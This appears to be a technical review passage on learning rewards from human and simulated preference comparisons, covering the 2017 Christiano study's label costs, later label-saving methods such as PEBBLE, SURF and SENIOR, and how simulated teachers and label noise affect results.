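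Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single steps on the robot tasks. The scheme for choosing pairs was less successful, and in some tasks it did worse than random selection. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced the experiment and published his code, used one reward model and random pairs instead. He still trained agents to play Pong from oracle labels and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from his own labels.

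### Labels, hours and dollars

The paper and OpenAI's accompanying post give enough figures to compare the judge's time with the agent's experience. The benchmark has no reward for the backflip or the Enduro driving behaviour described below, so the researchers judged both themselves.

| Behaviour | Labels | Judging time at 3–5 seconds each | Agent's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | 45–75 minutes | About 70 hours |
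| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | 65–108 minutes | 4 million frames |
| Playing an Atari game for points | 5,500 | 4.6–7.6 hours | 50 million steps |

The reported totals are at the low end of these ranges. The backflip took less than an hour, and no experiment took more than about five hours.

In an Atari run, the judges saw 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, or 275,000 steps. That is 0.55% of the agent's 50 million steps, which fits the paper's "less than 1%" better than the 0.1% in DeepMind's post. At 15 steps a second, the whole run is about 930 hours of play. Scoring all of it by hand would have been infeasible, but with the reward model the judges had to watch only about five hours.

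This reduction applies only to human feedback. An agent trained on comparisons still has to gather its own experience, and on Seaquest and Qbert it needed more experience than an agent trained on the game's own reward.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost $36 in labour and $25 in computing. At the same wage, 700 labels for a robot task cost between $4 and $7. Later methods such as PEBBLE (2021) still aimed to reduce the number of labels. The cost estimate assumes a single successful run and fast judges. Rahtz took about an hour to give his first 500 labels for Enduro, or seven seconds each, and found that labelling speed was the main bottleneck. Reusing saved labels cut a run from two and a half hours to half an hour.

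There is one figure for the other side of the account. OpenAI says that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. The result was

reward = spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × slide),

where spin is the speed of backward rotation, effort measures how hard the joints push in the direction they are moving, and slide is backward speed. The robot learned to flip with this reward too, but the researchers thought it looked much less elegant than the robot trained on comparisons. So the comparisons took less than half the human time and gave a result they liked better. This is a single behaviour, though, and the people who judged the elegance had developed the method. A backflip is also a favourable case for comparisons, since it is easy to recognise and awkward to put into a formula.

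### How a learned reward can beat its source

A reward model can do better than the reward that produced its labels. It has no more information about the goal than the oracle does, but it can reward the agent at more helpful moments. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this happened with 1,400 labels, because the model learns to reward any behaviour that high reward usually follows, which is a form of reward shaping that nobody had to design.

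A simplified version of Pong shows how a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the game's own, which gives 1 point when the opponent misses. Suppose that every clip collected so far in which the agent scores also shows the shot that won the point, and that no other clip shows the agent hitting the ball. A reward model could assign 1 to the point and 0 to the hit, or ½ to each. Both versions give the winning clips a total of 1, so they fit the labels equally well. The fitting procedure also penalises large weights. If the penalty is the sum of their squares, it is 1 for the first version and ½ for the second, so the procedure favours splitting the reward. An agent trained on the split reward gets half of it when it hits the ball, which makes it easier to learn which action won the point.

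Rahtz saw something like this in Pong, where his reward model, trained only on oracle labels, seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball.

The split reward can favor hitting the ball over scoring. An agent that hits the ball ten times without scoring collects 5, while one that wins the point with its first shot collects 1. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the extra reward need not have the form that leaves the best policy unchanged. This could explain the endless rallies in Pong. If the oracle is still answering, it soon receives clips of long rallies and rates them no better than clips in which nothing happens, so the reward for hitting the ball shrinks. Online feedback would then keep the useful part of the shaping while limiting the incentive to prolong rallies.

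Shaping is only one possible explanation for the result with 1,400 labels. The conference version of the paper adds that the difference may come from the scale of the rewards or from entropy regularization, a bonus for varied behaviour that encourages exploration. The researchers had rescaled the learned rewards and adjusted this bonus for them. Training on the task's own reward with the same scale and bonus would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

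People can shape a reward more directly, by preferring behaviour that adds little to the task's own reward. The contractors judging Ant were told to check first whether the robot was standing upright, and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. OpenAI concludes that people sometimes shape a reward better than the person who wrote the environment's reward. In Ant, though, a researcher wrote the rule about standing upright and the contractors applied it, so part of the advantage came from design work written in English instead of code.

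Reward shaping by humans can also hurt performance. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up study, found that oracle labels worked better than human ones. In games that need a lot of exploration, where the researchers had expected human feedback to help most, it instead created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour.

### How fair the comparison was

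These experiments compare learned rewards with a finished hand-designed reward, without counting the time spent designing it. An engineer with a new task would have to do that design work first, so matching the benchmark's reward with an hour of labels may be a better result than it looks.

Other features of the experiment favoured the learned reward. The robot tasks' own rewards were simple formulas, at most quadratic in quantities such as position and velocity, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler method would have been enough to learn them. The standard versions also penalise large torques (hard pushes by the motors). The researchers removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. This was reasonable for a test of human judgment, but it removed the kind of term that comparisons of clips would be likely to miss. On a real robot, someone would still have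 to write that term by hand or find a way to show torque to the judge.

The researchers also replaced the early end of an episode, such as when Hopper falls over, with a penalty that the reward model had to learn from the labels. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens so that the model could not read it. These changes made the test stricter, but they prevent direct comparison with results on the standard tasks.

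The evidence on human labels is the weakest, because each human result comes from a single run. Training on learned rewards varied more between runs, so a gap between one human run and the average of three or five oracle runs could easily be due to chance. The irregular progress on Hopper came from one contractor who deviated from the labeling schedule. The finding that human labels are between half as efficient as oracle labels and equally efficient is therefore a rough estimate.

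Scoring agents by the task's own reward also has a limit, because an agent that a person would prefer counts as worse if it earns less of that reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, kept this scoring because it is quick and researchers have no access to a person's true reward function.

### What re-tests have found

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent re-test, found less agreement between learned rewards and the tasks' own rewards. The researchers simulated six kinds of feedback, including comparisons, ratings and demonstrations, in ten environments. They fitted reward models to feedback on 10,000 segments drawn from agents at different stages of training, then used those models to train new agents. In three environments, the new agents trained from some kinds of feedback matched an expert agent trained on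 the task's own reward. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, the new agents did significantly worse.

Swimmer and Ant were among the tasks on which 700 labels had nearly matched the task's own reward in 2017. One difference is that Metz and colleagues collected all their feedback before training the new agent, which had also done badly in the 2017 tests. The versions of the tasks and the training algorithm were different as well, so it is hard to say how much the timing mattered. (They also describe the 2017 oracle as switching 10% of its labels, but its labels were all correct.)

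They also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the resulting agent performs. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the task's own reward, yet the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, the correlation was lower, but some agents performed nearly as well as the expert. A reward model that correlates well on recorded segments may still be wrong in states that a new agent visits, and a reward that differs from the task's own may still lead to the right behaviour.

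Other recent work gives the learner far more feedback than a person could. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with SAC, a standard algorithm trained on the numerical reward, on six MuJoCo tasks. The learning curves were noticeably smoother with preferences, unlike the unstable learning seen in 2017. But the program generated 256 new pairs from the reward at every update of the agent, enough to use up 700 labels in three updates. The experiment shows that an agent can learn well from plentiful synthetic preferences, but it has little bearing on how many a person would need to give.

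Ji and Chen (2025) report the strongest recent result in favour of human feedback in *Pref-GUIDE*. They used recorded ratings from 50 people, who had each watched an agent learn and rated it continuously for five or ten minutes per task. A program turned the ratings into comparisons by pairing moments within the same five seconds, because people's standards drifted over longer periods. It then fitted one reward model per person and combined the models' preferences between segments by vote. In two visual tasks, searching for treasure and playing hide and seek, agents trained on the vote did better than agents trained on a dense reward that experts had designed from distances and the area explored.

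Nobody in this study compared two clips, and during the rating phase the agents also received the task's sparse reward. The results also depend on pooling feedback from fifty people, which at ten minutes each is more than eight hours of rating per task. When each agent relied on one person's model instead of the vote, the treasure-hunting agents did slightly worse on average than agents trained by an older method that predicts the ratings directly. Ji and Chen had expected the expert reward to perform close to the best a hand-written reward could, but they tested only one such design and do not say how long it took to write.

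*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) compares preference learners with an agent trained on the task's own reward in 11 MuJoCo tasks. The preference learners receive the exact difference in reward for each pair, which carries much more information than a preference label. Two further tasks have no reward to serve as a baseline, because they use intransitive preferences that no reward function can reproduce. In one of them, a walking robot does better than another if it wins on two out of three features. To score a policy there, the researchers train an opponent against it and estimate how badly it can lose.

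## Experiments on reducing the number of comparisons

Simple robot tasks needed 700 comparisons in 2017, but harder ones have needed many more. In 2021, researchers used up to 50,000 comparisons to train a simulated arm on tasks such as opening a drawer. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours. Later papers report needing 2 to 20 times fewer. Most show a clear gain over an older method given the same number of comparisons. The reported factors are less reliable, because they often come from experiments with different clip lengths or budgets, and because programs that never make a mistake judged most of the comparisons.

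The experiments mostly use two collections of simulated tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, bodies such as Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped learn to walk or run. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window or pressing a button.

### Exploring first and reusing old experience

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) identify two sources of waste in the 2017 procedure. Its first clips show an untrained agent, so they are hard to judge and cover few situations. The procedure also used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's experience and so need a lot of new experience.

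PEBBLE therefore starts with about 10,000 steps of exploration without a task reward. In each state *s* the agent receives

r = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the *k*-th nearest of the states it has already stored. The reward is higher in unfamiliar states, so the judge's first clips show more varied behaviour.

After that, PEBBLE trains the agent with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that keeps all past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Each step is stored with a reward from the reward model in use at the time, so the stored rewards become outdated as the model changes. PEBBLE therefore recomputes all of them whenever it updates the model.

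Suppose the buffer holds three steps from a shortened version of Push. In one episode, the arm started beside the block and raised its gripper, which ended the episode. In another, it started from the same position, nudged the block and then pushed it further. The early reward model happens to give a high reward for a raised gripper.

| Stored step | Reward when stored | Reward after relabelling |
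|---|---|---|
| Raise the gripper | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Nudge the block | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Push it further | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, nudging the block is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 under the old rewards and raising the gripper is worth 0.5, so the agent learns to raise the gripper. The judge then prefers clips of pushing, and the program updates the reward model and overwrites the three rewards. Nudging the block is now worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.83 and raising the gripper is worth −0.4, so the agent can learn to push without taking another step in the environment.

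Without relabelling, the agent would raise the gripper again and store that step with the new reward of −0.4. The buffer would then hold rewards of 0.5 and −0.4 for the same action, and the algorithm would fit their average, 0.05, which neither model gave. One new step is enough to change the ranking here, but a buffer with thousands of outdated rewards would take much longer to correct. (SAC also rewards varied actions, which the example leaves out.)

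With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the task's own reward in Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with at least as many labels, this version did not match PPO trained on the task's own reward. With budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 labels, PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks. On Quadruped, relabelling improved performance a lot, and exploring first improved it further.

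The researchers also taught a simulated Hopper to do a backflip using 50 labels they provided themselves, compared with 900 in the 2017 study. The two studies did not score the backflips on a common scale, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the saving.

### Getting more out of each label

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two techniques to PEBBLE. The first is pseudo-labeling. The reward model predicts the judge's choice on unlabeled pairs, and if it gives one segment a probability above 0.99 (0.999 in some tasks) of being chosen, the program trains the model on that prediction as if it were a label.

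The other technique is cropping. The program takes a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each 60-step segment and keeps the original label, assuming that the judge's preference would stay the same. In Push, this assumption could fail if the block reaches the target only in the last few steps and the crop removes them.

A single confident pseudo-label has little effect on training, because the gradient is 0.01 at a predicted probability of 0.99, compared with 0.5 at a predicted probability of 0.5. Pseudo-labels can still matter because the program draws 10 to 100 unlabeled pairs for every labeled one. Cropping a pair after labeling can also make the prediction less certain, which increases the gradient. On Walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labeling and cropping each helped alone, and using both helped most.

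SURF did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels on all six Meta-World tasks tested, and on four of them it matched SAC. The label budgets ranged from 400 to 10,000.

Pseudo-labels can't correct a mistake the reward model is already confident about. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses additional information from the environment instead. Its network encodes a state and an action as a list of numbers and learns to predict the encoding of the next state from them. Every stored step is a training example for this task, so this training needs no preference labels. A linear layer turns the same numbers into a reward. If two different arm movements shift the block in the same way, their encodings should be similar, so a label on one also helps the model score the other.

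Metcalf and colleagues divide an agent's return by SAC's and average the ratio over training, so learning quickly also raises the score. The table gives the better of their two versions for each task.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Dynamics-aware, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The paper claims that 50 labels achieve what existing methods achieve with 500. By these figures, the claim holds for Quadruped, nearly holds for Walker and fails for Cheetah. (The abstract reports 83% for Quadruped with 50 labels, but in the results table that figure belongs to a competing method, MRN.) The improvement over PEBBLE at 50 labels is large on all three tasks. It seems to come from predicting what happens next, since an extra training task based on altered images made almost no difference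 on Walker with 50 labels.

### Starting from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers may need fewer labels to learn to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train a reward model on ten earlier Meta-World tasks and then adapt it to a new one. They look for starting weights ψ that minimise

Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ),

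where Dᵢ contains the labels for earlier task *i*, L is the usual cross-entropy loss, and α is the size of a gradient step. The expression measures how well the model fits each task after one step of adaptation, so the best starting weights are those that adapt quickly. On the new task, the program returns to these weights after every round of feedback and adapts them again to all the labels collected so far.

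Hejna and Sadigh gave their method a twentieth of the largest label budget used for PEBBLE, for example 2,500 labels instead of 50,000. Their method matched SAC's final performance on five of six new tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the smaller budget.

The labels for the ten earlier tasks came from those tasks' own reward functions, so someone had already designed ten rewards. A laboratory that has these functions can reduce the number of comparisons for a new task with little extra work, but one without them would have to collect human labels for the earlier tasks or find another source of labels, such as policies that already perform those tasks. Hejna and Sadigh also expect a model trained from scratch to do better if the new task is very different from the earlier ones.

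### Choosing clearer clips and exploring near them

Another way to save labels is to choose the pairs more carefully. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs the reward models were uncertain about helped on Quadruped and the harder arm tasks, but not on Walker, Cheetah or the easier arm tasks. The B-Pref benchmark tested such selection rules more widely. The models can be uncertain about a pair because its clips are nearly identical, and when Hejna and Sadigh had people answer the queries, many of the pairs were too similar to judge.

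*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs whose two segments are easy to tell apart. From a random sample of pairs, it keeps the 30% in which the gripper moves around the most, then chooses those in which the gripper's direction of movement differs most between the two segments.

SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It adds a bonus to the learned reward that grows with

g(p) = f_P(p) / f_E(p),

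where *p* is the gripper's position, f_P is how often that position occurs in the preference data, and f_E is how often it occurs in the agent's recent experience. The agent is therefore drawn to places that the judge's preferences favour and that it has rarely visited. The bonus fades during training.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks, with 250 labels on four and 1,000 on the other two. After a million steps, PEBBLE succeeded in 53% of attempts on average and PEBBLE with SENIOR in 86%. Adding SENIOR to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the labels, raised success from 54% to 97%. This combination reached 88% after half a million steps, while the best competing method reached 70% after a million. The competitors included QPA, which matches its queries to the current policy.

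These results suggest that SENIOR saves environment steps as well as comparisons. The evidence for at least a fourfold saving in labels is weaker, because the researchers varied the number of labels on only two tasks. The simulated judge was also an error-free program, so easier comparisons could not make its answers more accurate. The gain must have come from more informative clips and better exploration. Clearer clips could also reduce mistakes by human judges, but the simulations did not test this.

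### Sending only the uncertain pairs to the judge

The most recent of these methods, from *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), uses a small vision-language model to answer most of the queries. The model scores how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". The method adds up the scores over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as better. Agents trained on such scores alone did not achieve meaningful success, so the method also checks each label against the reward model's prediction by calculating −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the label.

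- If the value is low, the two models agree and the program keeps the label.
- If it is above 6.9, the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.001, and the program reverses it.
- If it is in between, the program may send the pair to the oracle, up to a fixed budget.

The oracle's answers train the reward model and two small layers added to the vision-language model, so that model's labels improve over time. One weakness is that if both models made the same mistake, the label would pass the check and the pair would never go to the oracle.

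On most of eight Meta-World tasks, the method matched PEBBLE's performance using half as many oracle labels. The reported reduction was larger on harder tasks and reached 80% for opening a drawer. Reusing the adapted vision-language model on a related task increased the reduction to between 75% and 90%. In one case, 2,500 oracle labels were enough to match PEBBLE's performance with 25,000.

### Budgets, gains and costs

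| Method | Labels | Main reported result | Saves | Raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | 400–1,400 for locomotion, 2,500–50,000 for arm tasks | Matched SAC with 1,400 labels on three locomotion tasks, and on six arm tasks | Comparisons and environment steps | Computing, to relabel the buffer |
| SURF, Park and colleagues | 100–1,000 for locomotion, 400–10,000 for arm tasks | Matched SAC on four of six arm tasks | Comparisons | Computing, to train on extra pairs |
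| Dynamics-aware rewards, Metcalf and colleagues | Mainly 50–500 for locomotion, 2,500–10,000 for arm tasks | Average score of 0.64 for the more robust version, against 0.46 for PEBBLE | Comparisons and environment steps | Computing and training time |
| Few-shot learning, Hejna and Sadigh | A twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget | Matched SAC on five of six arm tasks | Comparisons on the new task | Data and labels from earlier tasks |
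| SENIOR, Ni and colleagues | 250 or 1,000 for arm tasks | 86% success, against 53% for PEBBLE | Comparisons and environment steps | Computing, to track gripper positions |
| Vision-language labels, Ghosh and colleagues | 50–80% fewer from the oracle than PEBBLE | Matched PEBBLE on eight arm tasks | Oracle comparisons | Images and machine labels |

### How well the savings hold up

Label budgets in different papers are hard to compare because clip lengths differ. Park and colleagues say that SURF matches SAC on the window-opening task with 400 labels, while PEBBLE needs about six times as many. Their figure for PEBBLE, 2,500 labels, comes from the 2021 paper, which used 10-step clips on Meta-World. SURF's clips had 60 steps before cropping, so a person would have to watch about as much behaviour for SURF (48,000 steps) as for PEBBLE (50,000). SURF did far better than PEBBLE when Park and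 colleagues gave both 400 labels, so the improvement is real, but the factor of six doesn't measure it reliably.

The papers also differ in how they set PEBBLE's budget. Hejna and Sadigh measure their factor of 20 from the largest budget in the 2021 paper, which may have been more than PEBBLE needed. Ghosh and colleagues searched for the smallest budget that gave PEBBLE a reasonable success rate, which is a fairer starting point. But they counted any rate above 50% as reasonable, so their savings don't show how many labels a highly reliable policy would need.

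Unequal tuning could also exaggerate the gains. Ni and colleagues tried three settings for how quickly SENIOR's exploration bonus fades and reported the best, while PEBBLE kept its original settings. Metcalf and colleagues also kept the published settings for every older method. Published settings may suit only the tasks and numbers of labels they were chosen for. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests on Cheetah with 500 labels, SURF scored 0.56 and PEBBLE 0.86, although Park and colleagues had found SURF better on the same task.

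The evidence on harder tasks conflicts. Metcalf and colleagues tested six methods on pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. When the agents received numerical observations, no method with 2,500 labels scored as well as PEBBLE with 10,000. Even with 10,000 labels, the best score on the sweeping task was 0.48. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, report that their method's saving in labels grows with task difficulty. Their vision-language model has knowledge from earlier training on images and text, which might explain the difference, but the two papers also measure success differently.

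Mistaken labels reduce some of the gains. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests with error-free labels, SURF averaged 0.55 and PEBBLE 0.46. In a second set of averages that included judges that made mistakes, SURF scored 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53. MRN went from well ahead of PEBBLE to slightly behind it, while the more robust dynamics-aware version stayed ahead, at 0.68. The two sets appear to cover different tasks and budgets, so only comparisons within each set are safe. Ni and colleagues' query selection method performed much worse when 10% of the labels were wrong.

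Ghosh and colleagues also used a large vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a less ideal judge. On a few tasks, their method did at least as well with 10,000 of Gemini's answers as an existing method did with 20,000. At about five seconds per answer, that saves roughly 14 hours.

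## How synthetic oracles are built and how the choice changes results

The results for MRN and PEBBLE suggest that the program that answers the comparisons may affect which method looks better. Besides the usual error-free oracle, researchers have built programs that make random mistakes, make more mistakes on hard pairs, or base their answers on something other than total reward.

### Six simulated teachers

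Many researchers use the simulated teachers from *B-Pref*. All of them run the same short algorithm on a pair of segments.

1. If both segments have a total reward below a threshold δ_skip, the program gives no answer and the learner drops the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, the program reports a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a segment at random, with the probability of picking the first given by

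 P(1 over 2) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t.

4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

Here *H* is the number of steps in a segment and r_t is the reward at step *t*. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the program picks the segment with the higher G. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows its error rate approaches zero. The discount factor γ weights each step by its distance from the end of the segment. If γ is below 1, earlier steps count for less, as they might for a person who mostly remembers how the segment ended.

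The perfect oracle has β = ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five teachers changes one setting. The table shows how they label a pair of segments with rewards (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5).

| Teacher | Changed setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | None | First segment |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | First segment, with probability 62% |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | First segment, with probability 90% |
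| Skipping | δ_skip above 0 | First segment, unless both totals are below the threshold |
| Equal-preference | δ_equal above 0 | First segment or a tie, depending on the threshold |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Second segment |

The perfect oracle compares totals of 3 and 2.5 and chooses the first segment. The myopic teacher multiplies the three rewards in each segment by 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so it compares 2.43 with 2.5 and chooses the second. The effect is stronger on longer segments. In the 50-step segments the researchers used for walking robots, the last ten steps receive about 65% of the total weight.

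The two thresholds change during training. Both equal

δ = 0.1 × (H/T) × R_avg,

where *T* is the length of an episode and R_avg is the current policy's average return. This is a tenth of what the agent now collects, on average, over a stretch as long as the segment. If the agent averages 1 unit of reward per step, the threshold for the three-step example is 0.3 and the equal-preference teacher picks the first segment. Once the agent averages 2 per step, the threshold is 0.6 and the same teacher calls the same pair a tie.

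Researchers still use these teachers, sometimes with different settings. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to another kind of feedback, with two levels of noise. The milder level flips 10% of labels, and the harsher one flips 20% and lowers β from 1 to 0.5.

### The same constant can mean different amounts of noise

Multiplying every reward in a task by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the stochastic teacher much more reliable. In the example, the difference between the totals would rise from 0.5 to 5, and the chance of choosing the first segment would rise from 62% to 99.3%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that if a teacher labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving the difference in return lowers this to 75%.

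A teacher with β = 1 may be almost perfect on one task and close to random on another. Clip length also affects its accuracy, because a steady advantage adds up to a larger difference over more steps. In the environments of *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (2022), a stochastic teacher was much more accurate than an oracle with a fixed error rate. A good result with a stochastic teacher could mean that the teacher rarely erred, so β is hard to interpret without the share of wrong labels.

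The mistaken teacher flips 10% of labels whatever the reward scale. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that it errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, which produces labels that no reward function can explain, whereas a stochastic teacher errs mostly on close pairs.

Suppose segment A is better than B, and B is better than C. The mistaken teacher prefers the better segment in each pair 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference implies a reward difference of 2.2, so the difference between A and C should be 4.4, and the teacher should prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. No assignment of rewards to the three segments can therefore give 90% for all three pairs.

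### What the teachers revealed about learning methods

The *B-Pref* researchers tested PEBBLE and their PPO version of the 2017 method on four tasks: walking with Walker and Quadruped, and two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They ran each method ten times and averaged the middle half of the results. For the walking robots, the score was the normalized return,

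average return with learned reward / average return with the task's own reward.

A score of 1 means the preference learner did as well as the same algorithm trained on the task's own reward. The arm tasks use the success rate instead.

PEBBLE did better than the PPO version in most settings. Both learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and equal-preference teachers, which make no wrong choices, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. One possible remedy was to fit the reward model to targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, which resembles the allowance for random answers in the 2017 study. This made little difference on Walker with the mistaken teacher and 500 labels.

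On Quadruped, the equal-preference and skipping teachers were more useful than the perfect oracle, probably because the perfect oracle gives the same label whether a segment's total reward is higher by 0.01 or by 10. The reward model then learns to separate segments that are almost equally good. The equal-preference teacher labels pairs with close totals as ties, and the skipping teacher removes pairs in which neither segment shows much of the desired behaviour.

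The choice of queries also mattered on Quadruped. Agents earned higher returns when the teacher compared pairs on which several reward models disagreed, or on which one model's prediction was close to 50%, than when it compared random pairs. This was true even though these queries produced more ties when the teacher could report them. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible did not improve on random selection and took longer to compute.

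The timing of the labels made less difference. The researchers kept the total number of labels fixed and compared three schedules: batches of constant size, batches that started twice as large and shrank, and batches that started half as large and grew. In most tasks, neither changing schedule gave a large gain over the constant one. All the labels arrived during training, so the result does not cover cases where the judge gives every label before training.

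### Errors that depend on what the clips show

A person is more likely to misjudge two clips that look alike than two that are obviously different. To simulate this, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed error rate ε with a function *N* of the two segments:

P_noisy(1 over 2) = P(1 over 2) × (1 − N) + P(2 over 1) × N.

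They tried several ways of deciding where the errors fall:

- *Similarity*: errors are more likely when the segments are close together, either in the raw recordings or in a neural network's compressed version of them.
- *Magnitude*: errors depend on how much the segments differ in the size of some feature, such as torque, because jerky movement is hard to judge.
- *Margin*: the program flips labels on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the most similar totals.
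- *Hybrid*: the program combines the margin rule with one of the others.

Li and colleagues tested these errors on *RIME* (2024), a method designed to handle wrong labels. RIME measures how far each label departs from the reward model's prediction. For a label that names a winner, this is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave that label. RIME keeps labels with low values and reverses those with suspiciously high values.

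Filtering labels by their cross-entropy loss works best when errors fall on easy pairs. If the reward model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, a flipped label has a loss of 4.6 and a correct one has a loss of 0.01, so the error is easy to detect. If the probability is only 0.55, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60, and a filter cannot reliably tell the flipped label from the correct one. Filtering therefore works better on uniform errors, which fall on both easy and close pairs, than on margin errors, which fall only on close pairs.

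The clearest results came from the running robot HalfCheetah. The table gives RIME's average final return when different shares of the labels were wrong.

| Where the errors fell | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform) | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar segments, raw recordings | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Depending on torque | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
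| Small predicted margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

Results on other tasks were less consistent. On Walker, RIME did better with margin errors than with uniform errors at every rate up to 30%. It also did better there with errors that depended on torque than with uniform errors, perhaps because it could learn to recognise the affected pairs.

Li and colleagues report that on three locomotion tasks, the new kinds of error lowered returns more than uniform errors did in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate and in 46% at a 20% error rate. These percentages are imprecise because each comes from 24 comparisons, and the eight comparisons on each task share one uniform-error baseline, averaged over only five runs. On Quadruped at 10%, that baseline was 575 with a standard deviation of 270. The researchers also chose the mixing weight for one hybrid separately for each task and error rate, which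 may have made that hybrid look more damaging.

They also conclude that methods without a filter beat RIME in most settings. Their tables of final returns support this on HalfCheetah, where RIME had the highest average of the four methods in only 6 of 32 settings, but RIME was highest in 16 settings on Walker and 23 on Quadruped. SURF often did worst, probably because it trains on its own confident predictions, which can multiply a teacher's mistakes.

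Labeling errors on similar pairs are not always harmful. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the judge for balancing a pole on a cart, and it got 46% of the labels wrong. The agent still learned much better than with the same rate of errors spread uniformly across pairs, because most of the wrong labels were on nearly identical images, and confusing two almost equal pole angles does little damage to the reward model. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal, no judge they tried led to a successful policy.

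Another method gave less weight to the pairs most likely to have wrong labels. On Walker with similarity errors, this improved on RIME when the program was given the error rate. But the program also had to be told which kind of error the teacher made, which nobody would know about a new human judge.

### Judging the decisions instead of the rewards

All of these teachers start from the total reward in each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose judging segments by regret instead. (Regret here applies to a single segment, not to a whole training run.) If the environment has no randomness, a segment's regret is

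regret = V(start) − (total reward in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the highest return that the agent can still obtain from a given state. A segment has zero regret if every action in it was the best available. The probability of preferring the first segment is the logistic function of the second's regret minus the first's.

Suppose an agent on a grid starts five steps from a goal and loses 1 unit of reward per step until it gets there. In one segment it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps further away.

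| | Total reward | V at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps closer | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps further away | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The two segments tie on summed reward, but a judge who compares them by regret prefers the first with a probability of 98%. Knox and colleagues also describe one car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash and another that is still speeding towards a wall. Summed reward is higher for the second car because its crash comes after the clip ends.

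Regret also resolves the ambiguity about adding a constant to the reward. If the reward were +1 per step instead of −1, the agent's aim would be to avoid the goal. It could still do so after either segment, so both would have zero regret and the judge would label the pair a tie instead of preferring the first. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels on all possible pairs always determine the optimal policies, which labels based on summed reward do not always do.

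In environments with randomness, some synthetic oracles compare the expected result of each action with that of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

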